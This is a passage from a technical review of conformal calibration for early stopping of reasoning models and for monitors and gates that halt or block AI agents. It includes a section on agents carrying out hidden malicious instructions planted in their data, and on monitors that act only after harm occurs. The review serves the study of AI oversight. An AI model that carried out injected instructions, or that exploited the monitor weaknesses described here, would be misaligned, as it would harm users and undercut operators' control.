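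Of the monitor's 32 alarms, 29 were correct, but mainly because the agent failed so often. If a stronger agent succeeded on 900 of 1,000 tasks and the monitor's two error rates stayed the same, the monitor would halt about 123 successful runs and 30 failing ones, so four out of five alarms would be false. The best coding agents in December 2026 are far stronger than Ministral 3 8B, and a monitor for them would need a much lower false alarm rate.

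Two of the recorded runs show how little the rules can distinguish. In one, the agent kept attempting the same edit and failed the task. In the other, it changed the default permissions for uploaded files and succeeded. At least one rule fired at every step of both runs, so LeBet received identical evidence from each and halted both at step 73.

### Conformal bands for robots

A fixed threshold can work poorly when normal scores change during a task. For example, a robot's chance of failure may look high while it reaches for a cup and low once it has a firm grip. *Temporal Difference Calibration in Sequential Tasks* (Francis-Meretzki, Mutti and colleagues, 2026) uses a threshold that varies over time. Models that turn camera images and written instructions into movements control the robots, and a separate predictor estimates the chance of failure at each step.

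To set the threshold, they run the predictor on successful attempts and divide these into two groups. The first group gives the average failure score at each time step and the normal spread around it. For each attempt in the second group, they find the largest rise above the average at any time, measured in units of that spread. A high quantile of these values gives the multiplier h, and the robot stops if its failure score exceeds

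average at time t + h × spread at time t.

If successful attempts are exchangeable, a new one stays below this band throughout with probability at least 1−α. This guarantee bounds only the false alarm rate. The published algorithm measures how far scores fall below the average, but an upper band depends on how far they rise above it. This may be a notation error, though code that followed the algorithm as written would lose the guarantee.

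The experiments covered simulated household tasks and two real robot arms, with 532 recorded attempts on one arm and 780 on the other. The main results measure how well the predictor ranks failed attempts above successful ones. This ranking affects how many failures a band could catch, but measuring it doesn't test whether the band meets its false alarm rate.

In the simulator, an attempt ends as soon as the robot succeeds, while a failed attempt runs until time is up. A predictor could therefore look accurate just by raising its failure score as time passes. To prevent this, Francis-Meretzki and colleagues compared attempts on each task only up to the length of the shortest one. The same problem can arise with software agents that stop when they succeed.

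### When the harm comes before the alarm

E-valuator's verifier scores an action after its result is available, and LeBet halts only after the agent's current batch of tool calls has finished. Stopping at that point saves tokens, but it can't prevent the action that triggers the alarm from sending a confidential file or transferring money.

The missed detection rate doesn't account for this problem. Suppose a monitor halts 90 of 100 harmful runs, but in 60 of those 90 the money has already gone. Its missed detection rate is 10%, yet it prevented the harm in only 30 runs. Measuring detection delay as a share of the run's length doesn't solve this, because the harmful action can come at any point. An evaluation for harmful actions would have to record when the harm occurs and count only alarms raised before then as successes.

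The alternative is a gate, which checks each action before the agent carries it out. *What Can Be Enforced?* (Ray, 2026) studies gates that use a language model as a judge. Conformal risk control can bound the share of forbidden actions that such a gate lets through, if the labelled violations are exchangeable with those the agent will propose.

The small number of labelled violations is again the obstacle. Ray tested 23 judges on 132 instructions, of which 35 were violations, using half the data for calibration and half for testing. At a 5% target, the calibrated gate blocked every instruction with all 23 judges, because conformal risk control needs at least 19 violations to accept any threshold at that target, and half of 35 is only 17 or 18. At a 10% target, the gate with Gemma-2-9B as the judge let through 1% of the violations but blocked 78% of the legitimate instructions.

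Guarantees are harder to obtain for long tasks. One way to keep the chance of any violation below 5% over 20 actions is to allow a 0.25% chance per action, which requires 399 labelled violations. Ray notes that calibrating on whole tasks avoids dividing the 5% target by the number of actions.

A gate also changes what the agent does next, since a blocked agent can try something else. Ray ran an agent 949 times without a gate and 949 times with each of two gates, on tasks where some of the data contained hidden malicious instructions.

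| Gate | Actions blocked | Malicious instructions carried out | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 45 (4.7%) | 25.4% |
| Judge with 3 billion parameters | 78% | 4 (0.4%) | 18.0% |
| Judge with 7 billion parameters | 12% | 30 (3.2%) | 24.3% |

The stricter gate prevented most of the harm, but the agent completed considerably fewer tasks with it. The improvement with the less strict gate was not statistically significant. In a separate comparison of 389 matched runs, there were 29 cases where the agent carried out the malicious instruction only without the less strict gate, and 22 where it did so only with that gate. For the stricter gate, the corresponding counts were 34 and 5.

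Runs recorded without a gate can't fully predict how a gated agent will behave, and violations collected from them may not be exchangeable with those the agent proposes after a block. A monitor that ends the run avoids this problem because the agent behaves as it did during calibration until the alarm, and does nothing afterwards. The problem returns if the operator lets the agent try again.

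## Experiments that vary the quality of the confidence signal

A confidence signal can be bad in two ways. It is miscalibrated if its numbers are wrong, for example if answers given with 90% confidence are right only 60% of the time. It is uninformative if it doesn't rank right answers above wrong ones. A properly set threshold corrects for miscalibration, but no threshold can make up for an uninformative signal.

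### Overconfidence only moves the threshold

Suppose calibration for a 5% lost-correct risk sets a reasoning model's stopping threshold at 60% confidence. Replacing every confidence p with p^0.1 turns 30% into 89%, 60% into 95% and 90% into 99%. The new values are far too confident, but their order hasn't changed. Calibration now sets the threshold at 95%, so the model stops at the same step on every question as before, with the same risk and token savings.

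A serious problem arises only if the developer keeps the old threshold of 60%, because any trial answer with an original confidence above 0.6% now exceeds it. Learn-then-Test has a milder problem because it needs a list of candidate thresholds in advance. If the list still runs from 1% to 100% in one-point steps, only five candidates (95% to 99%) cover the range that 60% to 90% covered before, so the developer has fewer thresholds to choose from in that range.

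Real overconfidence can change how a model ranks questions by confidence. A model can become overconfident by sharpening its probabilities, for example by squaring them all and rescaling them to add up to 1. Suppose it splits one question 50/50 between two answers, and gives the four answers to another question 40%, 20%, 20% and 20%. After sharpening, the top answer to the first question still has 50%, but the top answer to the second has risen from 40% to 57%. The model is now more confident about the second question than the first, so it may stop on different questions. The guarantee still holds if the developer calibrates on the sharpened scores, but the savings can rise or fall.

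The order can also change if each exit of a network gets its own increasing function, because the running maximum compares scores across exits. Habib and Shihab tested this on their eight combinations of language task and network, fitting the functions on separate data, and found small differences. Without any adjustment, sets averaged 1.41 labels and computing them took 71% of the full network's time. Straight-line adjustments gave 1.45 labels and 68%, and adjustments based on each exit's distribution of scores gave 1.54 labels and 71%.

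### Calibrated and useless

The opposite case is a signal that is perfectly calibrated but carries no information. *Rethinking Calibration for Early-Exit Neural Networks* (Kubaty, Szatkowski and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a classifier that assigns 50% to each of two equally common labels on every input. Its confidence matches its accuracy, but because the confidence is the same on every input, a threshold can only stop all of them early or none.

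They also show that the strongest form of calibration would make early exit pointless. If every exit gave the true probability of each label for each input, all the exits would make identical predictions and the network would need only the first.

Even a well-calibrated and informative confidence signal may be a poor basis for stopping, because it estimates whether the current answer is right but not whether more computation would help. If no exit can classify an input correctly, calibrated confidence stays low and the input goes through the whole network with no benefit. Kubaty and colleagues instead train a correction that takes the later exits into account and gives such inputs a high score for stopping. This correction produced better accuracy than calibration for the same computation. *Conformal Thinking* addresses the same waste by adding a second rule, a threshold for giving up.

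Two common measures detect different faults in a confidence signal. Expected calibration error groups cases with similar confidence, then averages the gap between confidence and accuracy across the groups. AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen success gets a higher score than a randomly chosen failure, so an AUC of 50% is no better than chance. Sadhuka and colleagues report both for the verifiers in their E-valuator experiments.

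| Dataset | AUC | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| MedQA | 70.0% | 2.1 points |
| MATH | 69.2% | 18.4 points |
| HotpotQA | 65.4% | 13.7 points |
| AIME | 62.4% | 8.3 points |
| GSM8K | 60.2% | 5.3 points |
| MMLU-Pro | 59.2% | 8.6 points |

The verifier on MATH has the worst calibration of the six but ranks runs almost as well as the best. On GSM8K, the calibration error is less than a third as large, but the ranking is much closer to chance. A developer who picked a verifier by calibration error alone could easily pick the wrong one.

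### A verifier against the model's own token probabilities

Schirmer and colleagues isolated the effect of signal quality by changing only the signal. Mistral-7B solved MATH problems step by step while four monitors checked for wrong solutions. In one version, the monitors used scores from a separate 7-billion-parameter verifier. In the other, they used the lowest log-probability Mistral gave any token in the step.

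At a false alarm target of about 30%, the monitors caught over 90% of the wrong solutions with the verifier and about half with the token probabilities. Halting 30% of runs at random would catch 30% of the wrong solutions, so the token probabilities carry some information, but much less than the verifier. Mistral gets about 740 of every 1,000 problems wrong. The monitors would catch more than 660 of these with the verifier and about 370 with the token probabilities, and with either signal they could halt up to 78 of the 260 correct solutions.

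The token probabilities take almost no extra compute, whereas the verifier requires running a second model of similar size after every step. Measures that use the model's whole distribution over the next token did no better than the minimum token probability. One likely reason is that a token can be improbable just because a correct step can be worded in many ways.

The monitors detected nearly all the harmful output in FineHarm when they used a small verifier that other researchers had trained on FineHarm's training examples. With Llama Guard, a general safety classifier, they detected less than 80% of the harmful conversations in the provocation data. This suggests that a specialized verifier helps, but it is weaker evidence than the MATH test because the conversations in the two datasets also differ.

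### Prediction sets with thousands of tokens

A weak confidence signal makes prediction sets larger. Habib and Shihab applied their running-maximum method to three small language models, with every token in the vocabulary as a possible answer and a coverage target of 90%.

| Result | DistilGPT2 | Pythia-1.4B | Pythia-2.8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of the full model's top token | 26.1% | 39.1% | 40.4% |
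| Coverage | 89.9% | 90.3% | 90.2% |
| Average set size | 9,620 tokens | 7,162 tokens | 8,331 tokens |
| Cases that stopped early | 0.01% | 0.01% | 0.52% |

Coverage was on target, but the prediction sets were too large to be useful. The average set contained between a seventh and a fifth of the models' vocabularies, which have about 50,000 tokens. Nearly every case ran through the whole network.

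The models' early layers only partly explain the large sets. Text often has many reasonable continuations, so a set that must contain the actual next token 90% of the time has to allow for rare ones. Set size therefore depends on how badly the model scores the most surprising tokens, which top-choice accuracy doesn't measure. Pythia-2.8B was slightly more accurate than Pythia-1.4B but had larger sets. Even small sets would have had limited value here, because covering each next token doesn't guarantee that a whole sentence is correct.

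The running maximum wasn't the main cause of large sets, at least on the smaller tasks. Habib and Shihab checked this by calibrating a second set on the last layer alone. With DistilBERT on RTE, the method's worst case, sets averaged 1.68 of two possible labels, and the running maximum accounted for at most about 0.07 of that. The network would have returned both labels most of the time even without early stopping, because its final scores separate the two answers poorly.

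### Recalibrated scores that still broke the target

In an experiment by Sadhuka and colleagues, a monitor exceeded its false alarm target even after the verifier's scores were recalibrated. They adjusted the scores with isotonic regression, which fits a function that never decreases, so that about 20% of the runs with an adjusted score of 20% succeed. They then used the target error rate as the threshold, so for a false alarm target of 10%, the monitor halted a run as soon as its adjusted score fell below 10%.

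This fails for two reasons, and the first applies even to a single check. A calibrated score gives the chance of success among runs with that score. The false alarm rate is the share of successful runs that the monitor halts, so it also depends on how common success is. In an example from Sadhuka and colleagues, restated here as counts, 19,800 of 20,000 runs score 0.5% and 99 of these succeed, while the other 200 score 50% and 100 of these succeed. The scores are perfectly calibrated. With a 1% target, the monitor halts every run that scores 0.5%, including 99 of the 199 successful runs, for a false alarm rate of about 50%.

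The second reason is that a monitor checks the score repeatedly. Suppose 50 of 100 runs succeed. At each step, 20 runs score 10%, of which 2 succeed, and the other 80 score 60%, of which 48 succeed. The scores are calibrated at every step. A monitor that halts runs at scores of 10% or less would halt 2 of the 50 successful runs if it checked once, a false alarm rate of 4%. But different successful runs may score low at each step, so over ten steps the monitor could halt 20 of the 50, or 40%.

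Repeated checks would cause far fewer false alarms if each score were the true probability of success given all the scores so far. If the monitor halted runs at scores of 10% or less, at most 10% of the halted runs would have succeeded, however often it checked. If half of all runs would succeed when left to finish, the false alarm rate would be at most about 11%. Isotonic regression doesn't produce such scores, because it adjusts each score without using the earlier ones. Even with such scores, the first problem would remain whenever success is rare.

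The dependable fix is to calibrate on the lowest score of each successful run, as the single-threshold monitors in the previous section do. This works with the original scores, so there is no need to recalibrate them first. Recalibrating may even hurt, because isotonic regression often gives a range of scores the same value, which creates ties at the threshold.

### Training a model to rank its own progress

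Developers can also try to improve the confidence signal itself. Ordinary reinforcement learning rewards a reasoning model only for correct final answers, which can make its confidence less well calibrated. In *Process Supervision of Confidence Margin for Calibrated LLM Reasoning*, Wang, Zuo and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model this way with GRPO, a standard method. Average accuracy on five sets of mathematics problems rose from 54.3% to 62.1%, but calibration error also rose, from 10.1 to 13.0 points.

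Their own method, RLCM, adds a second reward:

1. Interrupt the reasoning at several points and make the model answer four times at each.
2. Record the share of correct answers at each point.
3. Read a confidence score at the same points from a probe on the model's activations.
4. Reward the model for the average confidence at points where at least half the answers were correct, minus the average confidence at the other points.

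The reward only favors higher confidence at good points than at bad ones. It doesn't require a confidence of 70% to mean a 70% chance of being right, but the calibration error still fell to 9.1 points, with an accuracy of 61.8%.

The early-stopping test used AMC competition problems, and Learn-then-Test set one threshold for answering and another for giving up. Models trained with GRPO, RLCM and a third method, RLCR, all met their risk targets. The RLCM model used substantially fewer tokens than the GRPO model at similar target accuracies, because the GRPO model kept reasoning until its accuracy was well above the target. RLCR trains a model to write its confidence as a number. Half of those numbers were 1% or less and many others were near 50%, so changing the threshold either made no difference or changed the outcome for many questions at once.

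Better calibration may not explain the token savings. On AMC, the GRPO model had a lower calibration error than the RLCM model (4.5 points against 7.0), although these figures are for final answers, not for the points where the models might stop. This result fits the view that ranking matters more than calibration. But the experiment compares different models as well as different signals, and the models may reason for different lengths. The GRPO model's probe was also trained on only 80 problems, while the RLCM model's probe was trained throughout the training run.

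### Confidence training without a stopping rule

Training models to predict their own confidence can shorten their reasoning without a stopping threshold. In *Learning to Stop without Learning to Stop*, Hosseini, Tigalappanavara and colleagues (2026) used 600 problems to train four models to predict how probable their own trial answers were. The labels came from the models' token probabilities, so they required no correct answers, and the training did not reward brevity. On mathematics, science and coding tasks, the trained models used 10% to 19% fewer tokens on average, with no statistically significant change in accuracy. Training on shuffled labels saved fewer tokens or none.

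These savings come without an error guarantee. A developer who wants one can calibrate a stopping threshold on the trained model, but the threshold may save less than it would have before training, because the model already leaves out some of the reasoning that early stopping would have removed.

The same experiments show that stopping on confidence can greatly reduce accuracy if the threshold is not calibrated for the task. DEER, which stops when the model is confident in its trial answer, halved the tokens used by Nemotron-Nano-8B but reduced its average accuracy from 64.1% to 48.7%. On the programming problems in HumanEval, accuracy fell from 89.7% to 47.1%. A calibrated threshold would have prevented most of that loss, probably by rarely stopping early on code.

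Factual questions are difficult for these signals too. In *Early Stopping in Large Reasoning Models* (2026), a survey with its own experiments, Qwen3.5-4B got 52.4% of factual questions right when it answered directly. With DEER and another early-stopping method, EntroCut, it got 46.5% and 45.9% right and used more tokens. The survey also estimated how well a perfect signal could do by picking the best stopping point for each question in hindsight. This gave higher accuracy with fewer tokens than full reasoning for all five models and in all three types of task. Some of that advantage is luck, because picking in hindsight also keeps correct guesses. Still, it suggests that stopping early could save a lot of computation, and that current signals miss much of that saving.

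### Hard questions and confident mistakes

An average guarantee can hold even when most early answers to hard questions are wrong. Suppose 900 of 1,000 questions are routine and 100 are hard, and a developer limits early wrong answers to 5% of all questions.

| | Routine questions | Hard questions | All questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of questions | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Early answers | 700 | 50 | 750 |
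| Wrong early answers | 10 | 40 | 50 |
| Wrong early answers as a share of questions | 1.1% | 40% | 5% |
| Wrong among early answers | 1.4% | 80% | 6.7% |

The system meets its 5% error target exactly when averaged over all questions. Routine questions produce so few errors that hard questions can have a much higher error rate without pushing the average above 5%. When the model stops early for a user who asks only hard questions, its answer is wrong four times out of five.

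The lost-correct risk that Dong and colleagues use can make this even harder to see, because it excludes questions that full reasoning gets wrong. If full reasoning would have corrected only 4 of the 40 wrong answers to hard questions, the lost-correct risk on hard questions is 4%. That is a fair measure of the harm from stopping early, but the user still receives 40 confident wrong answers.

Measurements of real systems show the same pattern. Habib and Shihab calibrated one threshold for 90% coverage on SST-2, the film-review task, but coverage on the hardest group of reviews was 66.9%. On BoolQ, where they grouped questions by correct answer, coverage in the worse group was 81.1%. On MNLI it was 89.4%, so the gap isn't always large.

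Giving each group its own threshold raised coverage in the worst groups to 80.5% on SST-2, 89.5% on BoolQ and 91.1% on MNLI. The SST-2 figure is still well short of the 90% target, but the hard group had only 72 reviews for calibration and 82 for testing, which puts the shortfall at about two standard deviations. The separate thresholds also increased the average set size on SST-2 from 1.04 to 1.23 labels and the share of the network's layers used from 32% to 48%.

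Results from Wang, Zuo and colleagues show how reasoning models' confidence changes with difficulty. They report total calibration error and the part due to overconfidence, and these two numbers determine each model's average confidence.

| Problems | GRPO accuracy | GRPO average confidence | RLCM accuracy | RLCM average confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 89% | 69% | 89% | 76% |
| AIME 2024 | 48% | 59% | 49% | 53% |
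| AIME 2025 | 37% | 57% | 36% | 48% |

Both models are underconfident on the easier MATH-500 problems and overconfident on the harder AIME problems. Between MATH-500 and AIME 2025, the GRPO model's accuracy falls by 52 points but its confidence falls by only 12. The RLCM model's confidence falls by 28 points, which is still only about half the fall in accuracy. If a developer calibrated one threshold on a mixture of these problems, an AIME answer just above it would be wrong more often than a MATH-500 answer with the same confidence. No single increasing function could correct this, because it would have to raise the confidence of the MATH-500 answer and lower that of the AIME answer.

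The threshold can instead depend on the question. *Conditional Factuality Controlled LLMs with Generalization Certificates via Conformal Sampling* (2026) does this for sets of sampled answers, using features of the prompt to predict how strict the threshold needs to be. Under some assumptions about how difficulty affects the scores, an ideal rule of this kind also gives smaller sets on average than a single threshold with the same overall coverage.

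These methods protect only the groups or features that the developer chooses, and the system must be able to identify them without access to the correct answer. The model's own confidence is a poor feature to choose, because it groups hard questions that the model gets confidently wrong with easy ones.

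## Tests where deployed tasks differ from calibration tasks

The guarantees in the earlier sections mostly assume that new cases come from the same source as the calibration cases. This assumption can fail in deployment if users start asking harder questions, the developer updates the model, or an agent gets a new tool that makes its runs longer.

### Which steps of the proofs fail

Under the rank argument, a new score is equally likely to take any of the 20 places in a ranking with 19 calibration scores. But if the new questions are harder, the true answer's score tends to land near the top, so the set leaves out the true answer more than 10% of the time, and we can't tell from the calibration data how much more.

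Learn-then-Test certifies a threshold's risk on the calibration workload, but the risk can differ on another workload. More data from the calibration workload makes the risk estimate for that workload more precise but doesn't account for this difference. For an e-process, whether the bets are fair depends on the distribution of scores on successful runs, which a new verifier or tool can change.

A change in the mix of questions can break a guarantee. In the previous section's example, the model stopped early with a wrong answer on 1.1% of routine questions, 40% of hard questions and 5% of all questions. If hard questions grow from a tenth of the traffic to half, the overall rate rises to about 20.6%, even with the same model and threshold.

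A model update can change the scores even if users keep asking the same questions, because the new version reasons differently. If a monitor calibrates on the highest score in each run, a threshold set on short runs can halt too many long ones, because longer runs have more checks and so more chances for a high score.

Part of the running-maximum proof holds however the deployed tasks differ from the calibration tasks. The set at an early exit always contains the final set, so stopping early adds no misses. But the final set is no longer guaranteed to have the stated coverage.

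### Policies moved to another benchmark

Dong and colleagues tested what happens when an operator keeps a certified policy after the task changes. They calibrated fixed token budgets and learned stopping rules on one benchmark, with a 5% limit on lost-correct risk. They then applied them unchanged to another benchmark with the same model. Across four models, they tested 44 pairs of calibration and deployment tasks.

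The fixed budget and the learned rule each exceeded the 5% risk limit in 18 of the 44 pairs. The highest risks were 50.8% for the fixed budget and 45.0% for the learned rule. The table gives the fixed budget's risk with Qwen3-8B, with tasks ordered by how long the model reasons about them.

| Calibrated on (average reasoning tokens) | GSM8K | AQuA | MMLU-Pro | MATH-500 | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
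| GSM8K (1,459) | 3.2% | 7.9% | 13.0% | 22.6% | 26.3% |
| AQuA (2,564) | 0.4% | 2.1% | 2.8% | 5.5% | 9.3% |
| MMLU-Pro (3,062) | 0.5% | 2.8% | 3.1% | 6.0% | 9.8% |
| MATH-500 (4,309) | 0.0% | 0.1% | 1.2% | 2.5% | 4.0% |
| GPQA (6,809) | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.2% | 0.6% | 1.8% |

In this table, the risk exceeds 5% only when the deployed task has longer reasoning than the calibration task. Across all four models, the fixed budget exceeded the limit in 17 of the 22 moves to longer reasoning, and the learned rule did so in 16. In the 22 moves to shorter reasoning, the fixed budget exceeded it once and the learned rule twice.

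The learned rule did not adapt better than a fixed budget, even though it uses each question's trial answers. A likely reason is that it also uses the number of tokens so far. On easy arithmetic, it learns that stopping after a few hundred tokens is usually safe.

An operator who watches only token use could mistake this failure for an improvement. With Qwen3-8B, the budget calibrated on GSM8K cut 70.9% of the tokens on MATH-500, while one calibrated on MATH-500 cut 13.7%. Budgets moved to tasks with shorter reasoning were usually safe but wasteful, saving 6.7% of tokens on average, compared with 24.3% for budgets calibrated on the new task.

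Recalibrating on half of the new task's questions brought the average risk below 5% in all 44 pairs, as expected on a random split. The recalibrated fixed budget saved 20.7% of tokens on average, as much as if the operator had calibrated on the new task from the start.

An operator using the learned rule also has to decide whether to retrain the classifier. Across the 32 pairs with a Qwen3 model, the old classifier with a new threshold saved 23.1%, compared with 21.1% for the fixed budget, and retraining raised the saving to 28.2%. With the two models that imitate DeepSeek-R1, the learned rule saved less than the fixed budget even after retraining (14.3% against 19.4%).

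Recalibration requires at least 59 labelled questions from the new task, or 72 to choose between the two types of policy. With 25 or 50 questions, no early-stopping policy passed the test, so the model went back to full reasoning. In the 37 pairs with enough data to compare sample sizes, the fixed budget saved 13.9% of tokens with 100 calibration questions, 19.1% with 200 and 23.8% with half the new task's questions.

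### Why thresholds held up better in *Conformal Thinking*

Wang and colleagues got a more encouraging result when they calibrated thresholds for Qwen3-8B on AIME mathematics problems and tested them on GPQA science questions, and vice versa. Risk stayed within the targets for thresholds with the Hoeffding margin but far exceeded them for uncorrected thresholds.

Part of the difference comes from what the two papers measure. Wang and colleagues limit the stopped-and-wrong rate, which counts only questions on which the model stops early. A harder question that keeps the model's confidence low can't add to that rate, because the model doesn't stop early on it. A fixed budget cuts off every long run, whatever the model's confidence.

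The papers' results agree for their most similar stopping rules. One signal in *Conformal Thinking* is the number of tokens so far, which works like a fixed budget. When Wang and colleagues calibrated on questions with short reasoning and tested on questions with long reasoning, the corrected upper threshold brought the excess risk under control for every signal except token count.

The two methods also leave very different amounts of room for the error rate to rise. Suppose the tests of shift used 50 calibration questions and δ was 5%, which gives the same 17-point Hoeffding margin as in the main AIME experiment. For a 20% target, a threshold then passes only if at most one of the 50 questions (2%) ends in an early wrong answer. The error rate could grow tenfold from 2% before it exceeded the target. With their largest calibration sets, Dong and colleagues accept a loss rate of up to 3.5%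 for a 5% target, and an increase of less than half from 3.5% would exceed that target.

For targets below 17%, the same margin rules out early stopping, so the system makes no early errors on any task. Dong and colleagues report such a case with R1-Llama-8B, where the learned rule calibrated on GSM8K never stopped early and lost no questions on the other two tasks. The *Conformal Thinking* results therefore show that a wide margin can keep errors within the target despite a large shift, but they are weak evidence that a tight threshold would transfer.

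The lower threshold, which makes the model give up, worked poorly when reasoning ran longer, because the confidence it requires rises on a schedule based on how long the calibration questions took. If those questions took about 2,000 tokens, the required confidence may already be high by then. The system would then abandon a solvable question that needs 6,000 tokens, because its confidence would still be too low.

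### Signals that survive a change of questions

In their main experiment, Xie and colleagues calibrated their stopping rules on well-posed GSM8K problems and tested them on four other collections of mathematics questions, using 12 reasoning models. Only one of the four, GSM-MC, takes its well-posed questions from GSM8K. The models' reasoning tends to be shorter on UMWP than on GSM8K, and longer on MiP and the mathematics part of MMLU.

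The table gives the average false alarm rate, the share of well-posed questions on which the rule halted the model. The target was about 5%.

| Signal | GSM-MC | UMWP | MiP | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length of the reasoning | 4.5% | 0.6% | 20.7% | 12.9% |
| Confidence in the trial answer | 5.1% | 2.1% | 16.7% | 20.2% |
| Entropy of the possible answers | 4.8% | 1.3% | 19.4% | 2.6% |
| Uncertainty phrases, maxwise rule | 5.4% | 5.5% | 3.2% | 2.6% |
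| Uncertainty phrases, random-arrival rule | 3.8% | 2.9% | 1.1% | 0.8% |

All five rules came close to the target or stayed below it on GSM-MC, but only the rules that count uncertainty phrases did so consistently on the other collections. The confidence and entropy rules use the same conformal calibration as the maxwise rule, so the difference comes from the signal. The maxwise signal is a ratio of phrases to tokens, so longer reasoning doesn't automatically increase it. This may be why the maxwise rule stayed near or below the target, but there is no proof that it will do so on other questions.

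A linear probe on internal activations did much worse. Calibrated on GSM8K with Qwen3-14B, it halted 6% of well-posed questions on GSM-MC, but about 40% on both MiP and MMLU. With DeepSeek-14B, it halted about 31% on both MiP and MMLU. MiP has only 52 questions, so its figures are rough, but a rise from 5% to 40% is too large to be sampling error.

Xie and colleagues suspect that such a probe mixes several kinds of information, some specific to the training questions. To check this, they restricted the probe to a single direction in the activations, which reduced false alarms on MMLU to 2.3% for DeepSeek-14B and 12.8% for Qwen3-14B.

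A shift can also make a rule less useful without increasing false alarms. The maxwise rule halted runs on 71% of the unanswerable questions in GSM-MC but only 49% of those in UMWP. The rule first checks after 250 tokens, and many UMWP runs end before then.

### One calibration for every task

*LYNX*, published in December 2025, deliberately reuses one calibration per model across tasks. It trains a probe and sets thresholds on MATH problems, then applies both unchanged to other mathematics tests and to CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge. The paper acknowledges that exchangeability would require separate calibration data from each benchmark, but accepts some miscalibration to make deployment easier.

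The table gives the results for QwQ-32B, a reasoning model with 32 billion parameters, at a confidence setting of 90%.

| Benchmark | Accuracy with full reasoning | Accuracy with *LYNX* | Tokens saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 95.2% | 92.7% | 33.0% |
| MATH-500 | 91.0% | 89.0% | 28.6% |
| AMC 2023 | 90.0% | 82.5% | 32.1% |
| AIME 2024 | 70.0% | 63.3% | 23.8% |
| CommonsenseQA | 84.6% | 84.8% | 34.7% |

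Moving away from mathematics did not visibly reduce accuracy, and the largest losses came on the two harder competitions, AMC and AIME. Those losses are uncertain because they amount to three of 40 problems on AMC and two of 30 on AIME. With a much smaller model, DeepSeek-R1-1.5B, the same setting raised accuracy on MATH-500 from 68.0% to 75.8%. Some of that gain may come from runs that would otherwise have reached the token limit without an answer.

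The main results are accuracy and token counts, which don't test the guarantee because it concerns the share of early stops that are wrong. A wrong early stop lowers accuracy only if the system would have answered correctly with full reasoning. Other early stops can offset that loss by keeping a correct answer that further reasoning would have changed to a wrong one.

The guarantee is also doubtful when deployed tasks match the calibration tasks. The published formula sets the threshold using only the points where stopping would have given the right answer. It therefore limits how many good stopping points the method misses, but not how often it stops at a wrong answer. If the probe gave the same scores to good and bad stopping points, a 90% setting would accept 90% of both.

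The formula also makes the model stop more readily at higher settings, but in the experiments higher settings saved fewer tokens. The results fit better with a different rule from the paper's worked example, which stops only when the prediction set contains "safe to stop" and nothing else. Even with that rule, a 10% error rate at each stopping point could become a much higher rate over a whole run, and one run in the paper has 24 such points.

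None of these four papers reports results from live users. Dong and colleagues come closest by running certified policies for Qwen3-8B in a working server, but they used benchmark questions. The model generated new reasoning for each question, and the learned rule stopped at the point predicted from the recorded runs in only 53–58% of cases, but the overall share of questions that stopped early was within five percentage points of the prediction. They also note that switching between benchmarks is a bigger change than most drift in real traffic, so their failure rates shouldn't be read as forecasts for a typical service.

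### Reweighting the old calibration data

An operator who knows exactly how the mix of cases has changed can keep the old calibration data and reweight it. Hultberg and colleagues extend their risk-control guarantee to this setting by weighting each calibration case by its likelihood ratio, which is the frequency of that kind of case in deployment divided by its frequency in calibration.

In the example where hard questions grow from a tenth of the traffic to half, each hard question gets a weight of 5 and each routine question a weight of 5/9. The 40 early errors on hard questions then count as 200, and the 10 on routine questions count as about 5.6. The weighted error rate is 205.6/1,000, or 20.6%, which is the true rate on the new mix. The operator would see that the old threshold fails and choose a stricter one.

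Reweighting makes the result less precise, because it now depends mainly on the 100 hard questions. By the usual formula for effective sample size, the 1,000 weighted questions give about as much precision as 360 unweighted ones.

The method also requires every kind of case in deployment to have some chance of appearing in the calibration data, because no weight can make up for cases that never occur there. Fang (2026) adds in *Anytime Valid Conformal Prediction on Streaming Time Series* that operators rarely know the weights, and that estimating them invalidates the finite-sample guarantee. The weights are known if, for example, the developer deliberately oversampled hard questions for calibration and knows their share of real traffic.

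Reweighting the old runs by type of question doesn't help after a model update, because those runs show how the old model behaved. The developer needs new runs from the updated model.

### What a halted run doesn't reveal

Operators can't detect a rise in lost-correct risk from the answers they serve, because they don't see what the model would have answered after full reasoning. Dong and colleagues therefore recommend periodic audits in which the model also finishes its reasoning on a sample of real questions with known answers.

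A small audit can detect a large shift but easily miss a moderate one. Suppose an operator audits 100 questions and recalibrates if early stopping loses 10 or more of them. If the true risk is 5%, the operator recalibrates about 3% of the time. If the risk has doubled to 10%, the audit detects the increase about 55% of the time. If it has risen to 22.6%, as it did when the fixed budget moved from GSM8K to MATH-500, the audit almost always detects it.

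A monitor that halts agents has the same problem, because a halted run might have succeeded. The operator can estimate the false alarm rate by letting a random sample of halted runs finish in a safe setting, such as a copy of the system where the agent's actions have no real effects.

Suppose the monitor halts 200 of 10,000 runs, and 7,920 of the others succeed. The operator lets 20 of the halted runs finish in a copy of the system, and 8 succeed. That suggests about 80 of the 200 halts were false alarms, for a false alarm rate of 80/(7,920 + 80), or 1%. With only 20 runs, the 95% confidence interval is about 0.5% to 1.6%. The estimate also assumes that the agent behaves in the copy as it would in the real system.

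Recalibrating only on successful runs that the monitor did not halt would make the monitor stricter each time. Those runs all stayed below the old threshold, so a new threshold with a 5% false alarm rate on them must be lower. It would halt 5% of the successful runs that used to finish, plus the 5% already halted, for a total of 9.75%. If the operator repeated this with new runs each time, the tenth threshold would halt about 40% of successful runs, even though the false alarm rate measured at each calibration would be 5%.

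### Detecting drift, and the limit on any guarantee

An operator can also use an e-process to test directly whether new cases are still exchangeable with old ones. For example, a bet could multiply the evidence by 1.5 when the new score is in the top half of all scores so far and by 0.5 otherwise. If the cases are still exchangeable, the evidence reaches 20 with probability at most 5%, however long the test runs.

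If a shift puts 80% of new scores in the top half, evidence that starts at 1 takes roughly 16 cases to reach 20. The evidence from this bet shrinks while nothing changes, so the operator would have to restart the bet from time to time, and every restart adds another chance of a false alarm.

The operator must also be able to see the score for every case. The model's confidence at the first check meets this requirement, but the full length of the reasoning doesn't, because early stopping cuts it short. A detector based on confidence can miss a shift that makes the model wrong more often without making it less confident. Dong and colleagues didn't test any drift detector, so their experiments don't show how soon one would have caught the failures in their 44 pairs.

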